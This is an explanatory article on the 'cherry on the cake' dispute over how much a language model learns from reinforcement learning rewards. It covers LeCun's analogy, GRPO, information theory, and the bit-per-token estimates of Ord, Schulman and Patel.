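# How much a language model learns from reward: the "cherry on the cake" dispute about reinforcement learning

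## Two ways to train a language model, and what a bit measures

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To generate text, it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by changing these parameters, mostly in two ways. In next-token training, the model predicts existing text, and the parameters are corrected using every token of that text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the parameters are corrected using a score for the attempt, called the reward. How much a model can learn from a reward has been in dispute since 2016, when the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared machine intelligence to a cake, with prediction as the bulk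 and reinforcement learning as the cherry. His reason was that a reward carries only a few bits of information.

### Predicting the next token

If each word or number is one token, the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees" has five tokens. A model might give "Water" a probability of 1/1024 as the first token, since almost any word can open a sentence. It might then give "boils" 1/32, "at" 1/2, "100" 1/8 and "degrees" 1/2, each based on the words before it. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of these five probabilities, about one in a million.

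Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that product. Logarithms turn products into sums, so each token contributes its own term, log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, the five terms are 10, 5, 1, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The opening word accounts for half of the loss and the easy words for very little.

Training then computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the parameters alters the loss fastest, and takes a small step that lowers the loss. This makes "100" slightly more probable after "Water boils at" and the other continuations less probable in total by the same amount, since the probabilities must sum to 1. Pretraining repeats this over very large amounts of text and needs no human labels, because the next word in the document is the correct answer.

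Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer they want the model to give, and train on the tokens of the answer. The answers come from human experts or from a stronger model. As *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) sets out, both stages use the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of those log(1/p) terms. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the method to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a system copies an expert's recorded actions without any reward. If the chosen answer opens with "Sure, let us begin", the loss trains the model to produce those words just as it trains it to produce the correct number further down.

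### Learning from a score

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning on physics problems. Given a prompt that states a problem, the model generates 32 complete attempts, called rollouts, each up to 20,000 tokens long. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Each attempt has to end in a short Python function that computes the answer. A checking program runs this function and a reference solution on typically five inputs and checks that their outputs agree to within a millionth. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

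Rewards can also come from human preferences. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model trained on those rankings scores new answers. With a verifiable reward, such as the one in the physics experiment, a program, rather than a trained model, checks the result.

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of attempts at the same prompt. Unlike the raw reward, it measures how good the attempt was for this model on this problem. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failed one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the four advantages sum to zero. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely, with weight 0.75, and the tokens of each failed attempt less likely, with weight 0.25.

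Lin, Yang and colleagues write the advantage in this plain form in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026). The usual version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.43 in the example, so the advantages become roughly 1.73 and −0.58. According to *OR Else* (2026), GRPO first appeared with the DeepSeekMath model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later applied it at larger scale to its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

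GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a successful attempt made a wrong calculation and then recovered, the tokens of the wrong calculation become more likely too. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 96% of groups of four contain no success. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, call this condition "gradient starvation". Larger groups make it less likely, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) connects GRPO's large number of samples per prompt with its complete reliance on comparison within the group to calculate the advantage.

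### The two gradients side by side

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when given x. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The two methods move the parameters as follows.

Supervised fine-tuning: the average, over pairs (x, y\*) in the dataset, of 1 · ∇ log π(y\* | x)

Policy gradient: the average, over answers y that the model itself generates, of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

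The direction has the same form in both lines. The lines differ in who wrote the text (an expert in the upper line, the model in the lower) and in the weight on it (always 1 in the upper line, and in the lower the advantage A, which may be negative). *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore treats supervised fine-tuning as a special case of the policy gradient, with text from a fixed dataset and an advantage of 1 throughout. Woodward and colleagues compare the two starting from GRPO. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its cap on large updates, successful rollouts enter the loss, to a first approximation, just as expert answers enter the supervised loss. Failed rollouts enter with a negative weight and have no counterpart in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

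The policy gradient is the gradient of the average reward, which training aims to maximise. The average reward is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all possible answers y, where R is the reward. Differentiating this sum gives terms of the form R · ∇π. Because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, the gradient is the average of R · ∇ log π over the model's own answers, and it can be estimated by sampling some of them. The reward is only a multiplier, so the checker doesn't have to be differentiable and can be a unit test or a comparison of two numbers.

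The advantage can replace the reward for a similar reason. The average of ∇ log π over the model's own answers is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities of all possible answers. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and subtracting a fixed number from every reward for a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. The subtraction does change the noise. Wen and colleagues show that subtracting the pass rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds, minimizes the mean square of the weights. The group mean estimates the pass rate.

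Comparing the weights needs care, because supervised training averages over the expert's answers and reinforcement learning averages over the model's own. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote the supervised gradient as an average over the model's own answers, which introduces a factor of 1 divided by the probability the model gives the expert's answer. An answer that the model would produce once in a thousand attempts then carries a weight of 1,000 when it appears, which compensates for its absence from the other 999. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for the tendency of fine-tuned models to do poorly outside their training data. To counter it, they multiplied each token's loss by the token's current probability.

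They trained a maths model of 1.5 billion parameters with each loss, using the same worked solutions. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with the ordinary loss and to 31.6% with the reweighted one. The gain shows that the weighting matters a great deal even when the text stays the same, though it does not prove their explanation. A comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning therefore changes at least two things at once, the text and its weighting.

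### Bits, surprisal and entropy

The bit, the unit in LeCun's argument, comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon credited the word to the statistician J. W. Tukey. One bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. More generally, an event of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, called its surprisal. A token to which the model gave probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a token that was certain in advance carries none.

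These are the terms of the loss described earlier. "Water boils at 100 degrees" had a loss of 20 in base 2, so it carries 20 bits for that model. Most training software uses natural logarithms and reports the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The next-token loss in bits is also the ideal length of a text's code in arithmetic coding, a technique that gives probable sequences short codes and improbable ones long codes. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark that treats language models as text compressors, relies on this technique. Good predictors therefore compress well. *Know Your Limits* (2025) cites language models that compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for the common compression program gzip.

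Surprisal depends on both the event and the predictor. A model trained on more chemistry might give the sentence about water a probability of one in a thousand, so the same five words would carry about 10 bits for that model.

Entropy is the average surprisal of an outcome that is still open. If eight tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 3 bits. For an outcome with only two possibilities, of probability p and 1 − p, it is

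p · log2(1/p) + (1 − p) · log2(1/(1 − p))

Shannon's curve of this quantity peaks at 1 bit when p is 1/2 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit on average. It carries 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 1/4 and only 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%. A single success at the 1% rate has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, which is possible because the 1-bit limit applies to the average over successes and failures.

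### Information and improvement

Shannon set meaning aside at the outset as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". That omission doesn't matter for designing a telephone line, but it does for training a model, because discussions of the cake tend to confuse three quantities that a simple example can separate.

If the training text contains a random ten-digit number, each digit is worth about 3.3 bits, so the data deliver about 33 bits of information. After a single small update the model may predict the number barely better than before, and after a thousand repetitions it may have memorised it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states the general principle that better prediction means a shorter code, so measuring the number's surprisal again after training gives a rough gauge of how much information the model has kept. Improvement at a task is measured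 separately, as the change in the pass rate on problems that were not in the training data, and memorising all 33 bits does not raise that rate.

Real training data also contain plenty of information that, like those digits, a model can store without benefit, though it is less obvious. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, fine-tuned a model on solutions from a stronger model that used a code interpreter. The student's accuracy first dropped as it picked up the outward form of tool calls, then rose as it learned to use the results. With more training on the same solutions, it kept absorbing incidental traits of the teacher, such as the length of its answers, while its performance levelled off or declined. *Know Your Limits* proves a related result, that training a model past the entropy of its own dataset makes it generalise worse.

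Woodward and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on their physics problems, using full solutions from a stronger model, so that every token of a solution delivered information. Their reinforcement learning run used a pass-or-fail result for each attempt. On problems adapted from textbooks and lecture notes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and supervised fine-tuning by 1.3. On problems from research manuscripts the gains were 5.9 and 0.4, and on a private benchmark of theoretical physics they were 5.7 and 3.3. The experiment covered one small model in one field, and the runs differed in more than the bits delivered. The reinforcement learning run generated 128 attempts at each of about 2,200 steps, while in the supervised run the model had to adopt another model's style of reasoning. Still, reinforcement learning produced the larger improvement on all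 three sets with far fewer bits per attempt in its training signal, so counting the bits delivered is not enough to tell which method teaches more.

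## LeCun's cake: what the comparison claimed

LeCun's argument, which he presented at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2016, starts from how many bits each kind of learning delivers. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports his wording as "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. By unsupervised learning he meant prediction without human labels. The machine observes part of its input, such as the first seconds of a video, and predicts the rest. Next-token training also fits this description.

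LeCun, in *A Path to AI*, a slide deck from January 2017, attached a quantity of information to each part of the cake.

| Part of the cake | Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | Pure reinforcement learning | One number, the reward, which arrives once in a while | A few bits for some samples |
| Icing | Supervised learning | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample |
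| Génoise (the sponge) | Unsupervised or predictive learning | Any part of the input, from any part already observed | Millions of bits per sample |

The words "for some samples" matter because a machine that plays a game may act hundreds of times before it receives any score. The lower figure for supervised learning matches the information needed to pick one of 1,000 equally likely image categories, which is log2(1000), or just under 10 bits. The millions presumably come from the size of video, since one uncompressed colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.6 million bits. But that is the frame's storage size, and its surprisal is usually much lower for a machine that has seen the preceding frames and predicts well, because most of the picture stays the same.

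LeCun's reason for focusing on the amount of information came from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections that learning adjusts, and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds. Setting all the connections would therefore take about 10^5 constraints per second, and Hinton argued that only perception supplies that many. A pass-or-fail reward once a minute would supply at most 17 million bits in a lifetime, or one bit for every six million synapses. The argument assumes that data must determine each connection separately. A learner that starts with most of its connections well set needs far fewer bits.

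LeCun qualified the comparison in two remarks on his slides. Under the millions of bits he wrote "But these are unreliable bits!" Elsewhere in the deck he explained that a camera records one of many plausible futures, so part of the information in a frame is due to chance. He also wrote "Not a jab at RL" and pointed out that his laboratory, Facebook AI Research, did reinforcement learning and had won a 2016 competition in the shooting game Doom. He was criticizing model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions earn reward without learning to predict their effects. He thought it worked in games but not really in the real world.

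Synced reports that by February 2019 LeCun had replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", the term for methods in which the labels come from the data itself, as in pretraining. The new name removed a confusion without changing the argument. His slides for a lecture that October, *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019), kept the same bit counts but put quotation marks around "Pure". He also changed the title of the cake slide from how much information the machine needs to predict to how much information it receives during learning. On a companion slide, he replaced the bits per trial with "weak feedback", "medium feedback" and "a lot of feedback", which also removed the warning about unreliable bits.

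### What "pure" meant

LeCun did not define "pure" on either set of slides, but he came close to defining it with an example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*. A person driving beside a cliff knows that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over it. A reinforcement learning system that starts from scratch, without a model of the world, has to fall off the cliff thousands of times to learn that this is a bad idea, thousands more to learn how to avoid the edge, and millions more to learn to avoid it in every situation.

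Those numbers are rhetorical, but LeCun had listed measured ones in 2019. One system needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play on Atari video games to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes, about 330 times as long. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, used 200 years of play, and OpenAI's robot hand needed 10,000 years of simulation to handle a Rubik's cube. Fast simulators can supply that much practice, but a car learning on real roads has to drive in real time, and a crash may destroy it.

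A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about 20 hours. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun attributed this to background knowledge, which people acquire mostly by observation from the first months of life. The teenager still practises and learns from mistakes, but on LeCun's account, earlier prediction makes those trials far more productive. The Atari figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a learner with background knowledge gets from each trial.

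Pretraining gives a language model such knowledge. Without it, a model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write "Water boils at 100 degrees" about once in 10^25 attempts, and it would learn nothing until then. If a pretrained model, asked at what temperature water boils, answers correctly in one attempt out of four, a group of four attempts contains at least one success about 68% of the time. The reward then only has to favour an answer that the model already gives, and doesn't have to teach it English or what water is.

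A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit whether or not the model has been pretrained, but a pretrained model needs fewer bits to reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning on language models nearly always starts from a pretrained model, so LeCun's case against "pure" reinforcement learning does not carry over without further argument. Language models are also usually trained in the order one would assemble his cake, with pretraining first and reinforcement learning near the end.

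### Four claims in one picture

The cake packs together four claims that need separate support:

1. A reward delivers less information per sample than a label or a stretch of video or text.
2. A model learns less from a reward.
3. Reinforcement learning contributes less to what the model can do.
4. Reinforcement learning should come last and take little of the computing budget.

LeCun made the claim about delivery on his slides. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he used it to support the claim about learning, saying that a machine that gets a single number per trial can't learn anything very complicated without a great many trials. The claim about ability comes from the comparison itself, in which the cake stands for intelligence. The idea of a computing budget comes from the picture of a small cherry added at the end, since his slides don't set one.

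A model learns less from a training signal with fewer bits only if it can use about the same share of the bits in each case. LeCun's own comments on prediction describe a case where more bits did not produce a better learner. Video provides far more bits per sample than text, yet in 2019 LeCun wrote that filling in missing parts "works great" for language and "so-so" for images. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that nobody had really succeeded in training a machine to represent the visual world just by watching video. He explained that a network can score every word in a dictionary of perhaps 100,000 entries, but nobody knew how to represent all the plausible continuations of a video clip.

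Even if a model does learn less from rewards, reinforcement learning matters less for ability only if every bit learned adds about equally to ability. Someone who has read every manual on safes has taken in millions of bits but still cannot open a safe with an unknown four-digit code. The code is only log2(10,000), or about 13 bits, but learning it would let them open the safe.

The step from information per trial to ability also requires a limit on the number of trials, because small gains can add up. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes its reward as 0 until the final step of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. One result gives very little information about which moves were good, but ELF OpenGo, a similar program on LeCun's 2019 list, played 20 million games. At 1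 bit per result at most, the results provided up to 20 million bits, about as much as a handful of video samples by LeCun's count. Programs of this type also get information by using the rules of the game to search ahead.

Even if reinforcement learning adds only a small part of a model's final ability, that part may take a lot of computation. Finding a four-digit code by trying combinations in turn, for example, takes about 5,000 attempts on average, which is far more work than reading a manual once. A developer dividing a computing budget has to estimate what the next hour of each kind of training would add, and can't work that out from how much each kind contributed in the past.

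A small contribution from reinforcement learning doesn't have to come last, and sometimes it belongs near the beginning. Silver and colleagues give the example of hitting a nut with a rock to see whether it breaks, which they call active perception. An animal that learns early on, through reward, to do this will see the insides of many nuts, which gives it material for prediction that an animal that only watches never gets.

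### A cake with many cherries

According to Synced, researchers at DeepMind answered LeCun's slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, showed the picture in his talk at NIPS in 2017. Abel's notes from the conference, *nips 2017*, record Abbeel's summary, "Cherries everywhere!", and his claim that a method called hindsight experience replay was exactly this cake. The notes also record his concession that there was a huge gap in learning efficiency between reinforcement learning and people. He thus accepted LeCun's diagnosis of sparse rewards and proposed to make them less sparse.

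*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the method for a robotic arm that pushes, slides, or picks up and places objects. The arm is told only whether it completed the task. If its goal is to push a puck to point A and the puck stops at point B, ordinary reinforcement learning records a failure, and the system learns nothing if every attempt fails.

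Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt a second time with a different goal. As *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) describes it, the program picks a state that the arm reached later in the same attempt, makes it the goal, and recalculates the reward. The failed push to A becomes a successful push to B. Because the system that chooses the actions takes the goal as an input, practice at reaching B can also help it reach A. The method requires an off-policy learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen in pursuit of a different goal.

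Andrychowicz and colleagues reported that training on these tasks failed without hindsight replay. They trained a system in a physics simulation, and it then completed the task on a physical robot.

The result shows how much a learner can extract from an attempt that earned no reward, but it is a weaker rebuttal to LeCun than the picture of the cherries suggests. The program chose B as the goal because the puck went there, so success was certain and the relabelled success adds no information of its own. The information comes from observing where the puck went, which LeCun would count as part of the sponge. The method also requires goals that the program can swap. It can do this with positions on a table, but it can't turn a lost game of chess into a win by changing the label.

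For a workshop at the conference, Abbeel's *Reducing Data Needs for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* listed hindsight replay alongside recent model-based methods, which learn to predict the effects of actions, roughly as LeCun had recommended. Abbeel said the model-based methods needed a hundredth of the data that the more common model-free ones did.

### Reward as the goal

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind gave a more radical reply in 2021. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". To minimise its hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the location. On this view, perception, memory and social skill don't need separate objectives, because maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment requires all of them. The reward can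 be arbitrary. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects would eventually benefit from understanding tides, persuading people to help and building a company.

This is a claim about which objective gives rise to abilities. LeCun's count concerns where the knowledge behind those abilities comes from, and both can be true. Silver and colleagues consider the objection that a reward signal may contain too little information. They do not dispute that rewards carry few bits, but reply that an effective agent may use other signals as well. It can learn to estimate future reward from what it observes and then learn from changes in its own estimates. It can also predict observations and plan with those predictions, or watch other agents. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will succeed in practice, but offer no theoretical guarantee that learning will take a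 reasonable number of samples. Their argument depends mostly on this conjecture, because a learning system might run out of trials before it acquires the many abilities a perfect reward-maximiser would need.

Their case against prediction is stronger. Prediction helps an agent understand what it observes but gives it no principle for choosing what to do. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of amateur chess players would play like an amateur if it played the moves it predicted. Silver and colleagues extend the point to any fixed dataset, which they say may be enough only for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. They remark that plenty of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

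LeCun also thought that prediction alone could not choose actions. The agent in his slides has an objective that measures its "happiness", and it acts to optimise that objective. He differed on how the agent should get from the objective to behaviour. One example in his 2019 lecture is a system that learned to drive from overhead video of a motorway. It first learned to predict how the surrounding cars would move. LeCun and his collaborators then trained it to drive in the predicted traffic, with a penalty that rose when the car drifted out of its lane or came too close to another. The method worked only when they also penalised situations in which the predictions were uncertain.

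The cost in this system is differentiable, so its gradient shows how each steering or acceleration command should change. A policy gradient gets much less from a reward, which only makes whatever the model did more or less likely. LeCun's driver can therefore pursue a goal without having to crash to learn each lesson, provided its predictions are good. Silver and colleagues also allow for this kind of planning, but they expect an agent to need continual interaction with the real environment to find and correct the gaps in its knowledge.

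Silver returned to the theme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay written with Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. The essay comes from a forthcoming book, *Designing an Intelligence*, according to Crouse (2025) in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* Silver and Sutton attribute the sweeping generality of language models to training on human data, and they predict that the next generation of agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". One of their reasons, as summarised in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), is that progress driven only by supervised learning from human data is slowing. If so, the number of bits in a page of text matters less than whether developers can still find pages that teach the model something new.

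"Predominantly" contradicts the idea that learning through trial and error should be a small final step, but it is consistent with the bit counts. In Silver and colleagues' framework, an agent receives an observation after every action, and the reward is one special number among the things it observes. An agent that learned mostly from experience could therefore still get nearly all of its information by predicting those observations.

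LeCun has been cautious about how far prediction will go. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called it "unbelievably successful" in language processing and described self-supervised learning as the best shot available. He said it was not clear whether this approach would lead to human-level intelligence or only to that of a cat.

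## Counting the bits in a reward

LeCun counted bits for video games, labels and images. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a similar count for language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compared how many bits a model can gain per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward.

### Ord's estimate per token

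In pretraining, the number of bits per token falls as the model learns. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, the next token carries about 16 bits, since log2(50,000) is 15.6 and log2(100,000) is 16.6. Once the model has learned how often each token occurs, the average surprisal drops to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model also makes good use of the preceding text, Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits, which he considers a fair figure for most of pretraining.

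A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and an updated version used about 23,000. Ord therefore assumed rollouts of at least 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token.

For longer tasks, Ord looked at how OpenAI's model o3 did in tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guessed that o3 generates about a million tokens in an attempt at such a task. If so, the reward provides less than a millionth of a bit per token.

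These are 30,000 and 3 million times smaller than the 3 bits per token of text. The 3-bit figure is rough, though. John Schulman, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at about 1 bit per token, which would reduce the ratios to 10,000 and 1 million.

Training on generated tokens also takes more compute than training on existing text. By Schulman's accounting, training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it once. In reinforcement learning the model has to generate the token first, which brings the total to four times as much. The difference in time is larger, because a model generates tokens one after another but can process existing text in parallel.

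### Why a large update carries so little

A single rollout changes every parameter that training can adjust, possibly billions of them, so it may seem that the model must learn more than one bit from it. Schulman's argument against this starts from the form of the update, which is a product:

G = A · ∇ log π(rollout)

Here A is the advantage. The other factor depends only on the model and on the text it wrote, so anyone who had both could calculate it without knowing which answers earn a reward. Everything that G reveals about the reward function R therefore comes through A. In information theory, the mutual information I(G; R) is the average number of bits by which knowing G reduces the uncertainty about R. Processing a message cannot add information about its source, which gives

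I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

where the history is the current model and its training so far, and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, H(A) is at most log2(B), regardless of the size of the model. If the model never succeeds, the advantage is always zero and so is H(A).

Schulman limits the claim to policy gradients. A method that also trains the model to predict what it observes could learn far more from each rollout. His proof also assumes that the text of a rollout contains no information about the reward function. That holds when a model works alone on a maths problem. But an agent that runs tests as it writes a program sees the results, which may reveal what counts as success. In that case, H(A) is no longer a strict limit on the information in the update. Ord's million-token rollouts are mostly of this kind. A policy gradient still doesn't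 train the model to predict the test results, so most of the extra information probably goes unused.

### The check against GPT-4

Ord tested his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4. He assumed that the model had 10^12 parameters, which he converted to 3 × 10^13 bits, and that it was trained on 10^13 tokens of text. Dividing the bits by the tokens gives 3 bits of capacity per token, the same as his estimate of the information each token provides. The close match surprised him a little, but he concluded that his estimate had passed the test.

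The conversion assumes 30 bits per parameter, roughly the size of a 32-bit number, but a model can't remember that much. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by generating random facts about invented people, such as birthdays and employers. Because the facts were random, the number of bits needed to record them was known exactly. The researchers trained models of many sizes on text that stated these facts and calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 after 100 exposures. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits after training didn't reduce this capacity, so most of the bits in a 32-bit parameter were not storing facts.

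Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The figure depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own small models. All of these measurements are far below 30 bits per parameter.

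At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-4, on Ord's figures, could store 2 × 10^12 bits, or 0.2 bits per token of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 0.36 bits per token. The close match came from using the size of the file as the capacity. GPT-4's size is also uncertain, and Allen-Zhu and Li call its trillion parameters a rumour. If GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the result would hardly change, because they found that such models store only 1.3 times less than ordinary ones of the same total size.

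The failed check shows that a model of that size can keep at most about a tenth of the 3 bits that each token delivers, but it does not refute the 3-bit figure itself. If pretraining leaves 0.2 bits per token in the model, the gap to the reward shrinks from 30,000 to 2,000 for rollouts of 10,000 tokens, and from 3 million to 200,000 for rollouts of a million. This comparison favours reinforcement learning because it counts only what a model can keep from text, but the most that a reward could deliver.

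Real training text is also messier than lists of facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less of the useful material. For Ord's GPT-4, that would be about 0.05 bits per parameter, or 0.005 per token, which is still 50 times the ceiling for a reward after 10,000 tokens and 5,000 times the ceiling for a reward after a million. Ord's ratios are therefore too high as estimates of what models retain, but none of these corrections changes his conclusion that pretraining puts far more information into a model per token than reinforcement learning does.

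### Patel's formula and the pass rate

Ord's gap comes mostly from the length of rollouts. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argued that this was only half of the problem. He split the efficiency of training into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Each sample gets one piece of feedback, and a sample is a single token in pretraining but a whole rollout in reinforcement learning. Long rollouts therefore reduce samples per FLOP. To isolate the other factor, Patel imagined an answer one token long, so that a sample takes about the same compute in both kinds of training.

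Let p be the model's pass rate. In supervised training, the model learns which token was right, and Patel counted that token's surprisal, log2(1/p). In reinforcement learning, the model learns only whether its own guess was right, and he counted the entropy of that outcome, H(p).

| Pass rate | Supervised label, log2(1/p) | Pass-or-fail reward, H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
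| 1/100 | 6.6 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 0.081 bits |

The top row describes an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It gets about 92,000 times as much information from a label as from a reward, even though the reward arrives after a single token. Nearly all its guesses are wrong, and ruling out one token in 100,000 gives it almost no information.

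Patel originally treated the number of attempts needed to find a success as an additional handicap. A reader pointed out that the entropy already includes it. At a pass rate of 1/100, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens 1% of the time, so it contributes 0.066 bits to the average. A failure carries 0.014 bits and happens 99% of the time, which brings the total to about 0.081. Patel corrected the passage but kept a separate point about noise. Most of the information comes from successes, which are rare enough that a batch of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing none, while the next batch may contain three.

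The pass rate also determines whether GRPO can use the rewards at all. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the chance that a group of N rollouts contains both a success and a failure, and so produces a gradient, as

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

The chance that a group of eight rollouts includes both passes and failures is 99% at a pass rate of 1/2, but 8% at 1/100 or 99/100, and less than 1 in 10,000 at 1/100,000. A group in which every rollout fails carries a little information, since it suggests that the model's usual answers are wrong, but GRPO discards it.

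Near a pass rate of 50%, the information per rollout falls off slowly. One success in a group of eight still corresponds to 0.54 bits per rollout, according to *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), so developers don't need problems that a model solves exactly half the time.

### Why a reward never beats the full label

The table's label column gives the surprisal of one outcome, in which the right answer is the token with probability p, but its reward column gives an average over both outcomes. This mismatch makes the reward in the bottom row seem to provide more than five times as much information as the label, which several readers objected can't be right. A fair comparison has to average over the outcomes in both columns.

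Suppose the model gives three possible answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that these probabilities are accurate. The label reveals which answer is right. Its average information is the entropy of the three probabilities:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits

With a reward, the model first draws a guess according to the same probabilities and then learns whether it was right. A guess of A yields H(0.5), or 1 bit. A guess of B yields H(0.3), which is 0.88 bits, and a guess of C yields H(0.2), which is 0.72. The average over the guesses is

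0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.91 bits

The reward leaves out information when the model guesses wrong. If the model guesses A and fails, the reward doesn't show whether B or C is correct.

The result holds for any set of probabilities. Anyone who knows the right answer can work out the reward for every possible guess, so the reward can't contain any information that the label doesn't. The two provide the same amount of information when there are only two possible answers, because learning that one is wrong reveals the other. This also corrects the last row of the table. If the model is 99% sure of one token and a single alternative has the remaining 1%, the label and the reward both provide 0.081 bits on average. If a thousand equally likely alternatives share the 1%, the label provides about 0.18 bits, while the reward still provides about 0.08.

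The correction removes the range in which Patel thought a reward was more informative, so it makes his case against reinforcement learning slightly stronger. It changes nothing at low pass rates. The correction assumes a label exists, but for a problem nobody has solved, a developer may have a program that checks answers and no right answer to show the model.

### The argument over the axis

On an ordinary scale of pass rates, the reward is reasonably informative over much of the range. Patel considered this misleading and switched to a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 is as wide as the step from 1/10 to 1. He argued that scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computation, imply that each tenfold step takes about the same amount of computation. On the logarithmic scale, rewards are useful only in a narrow range at the end of training.

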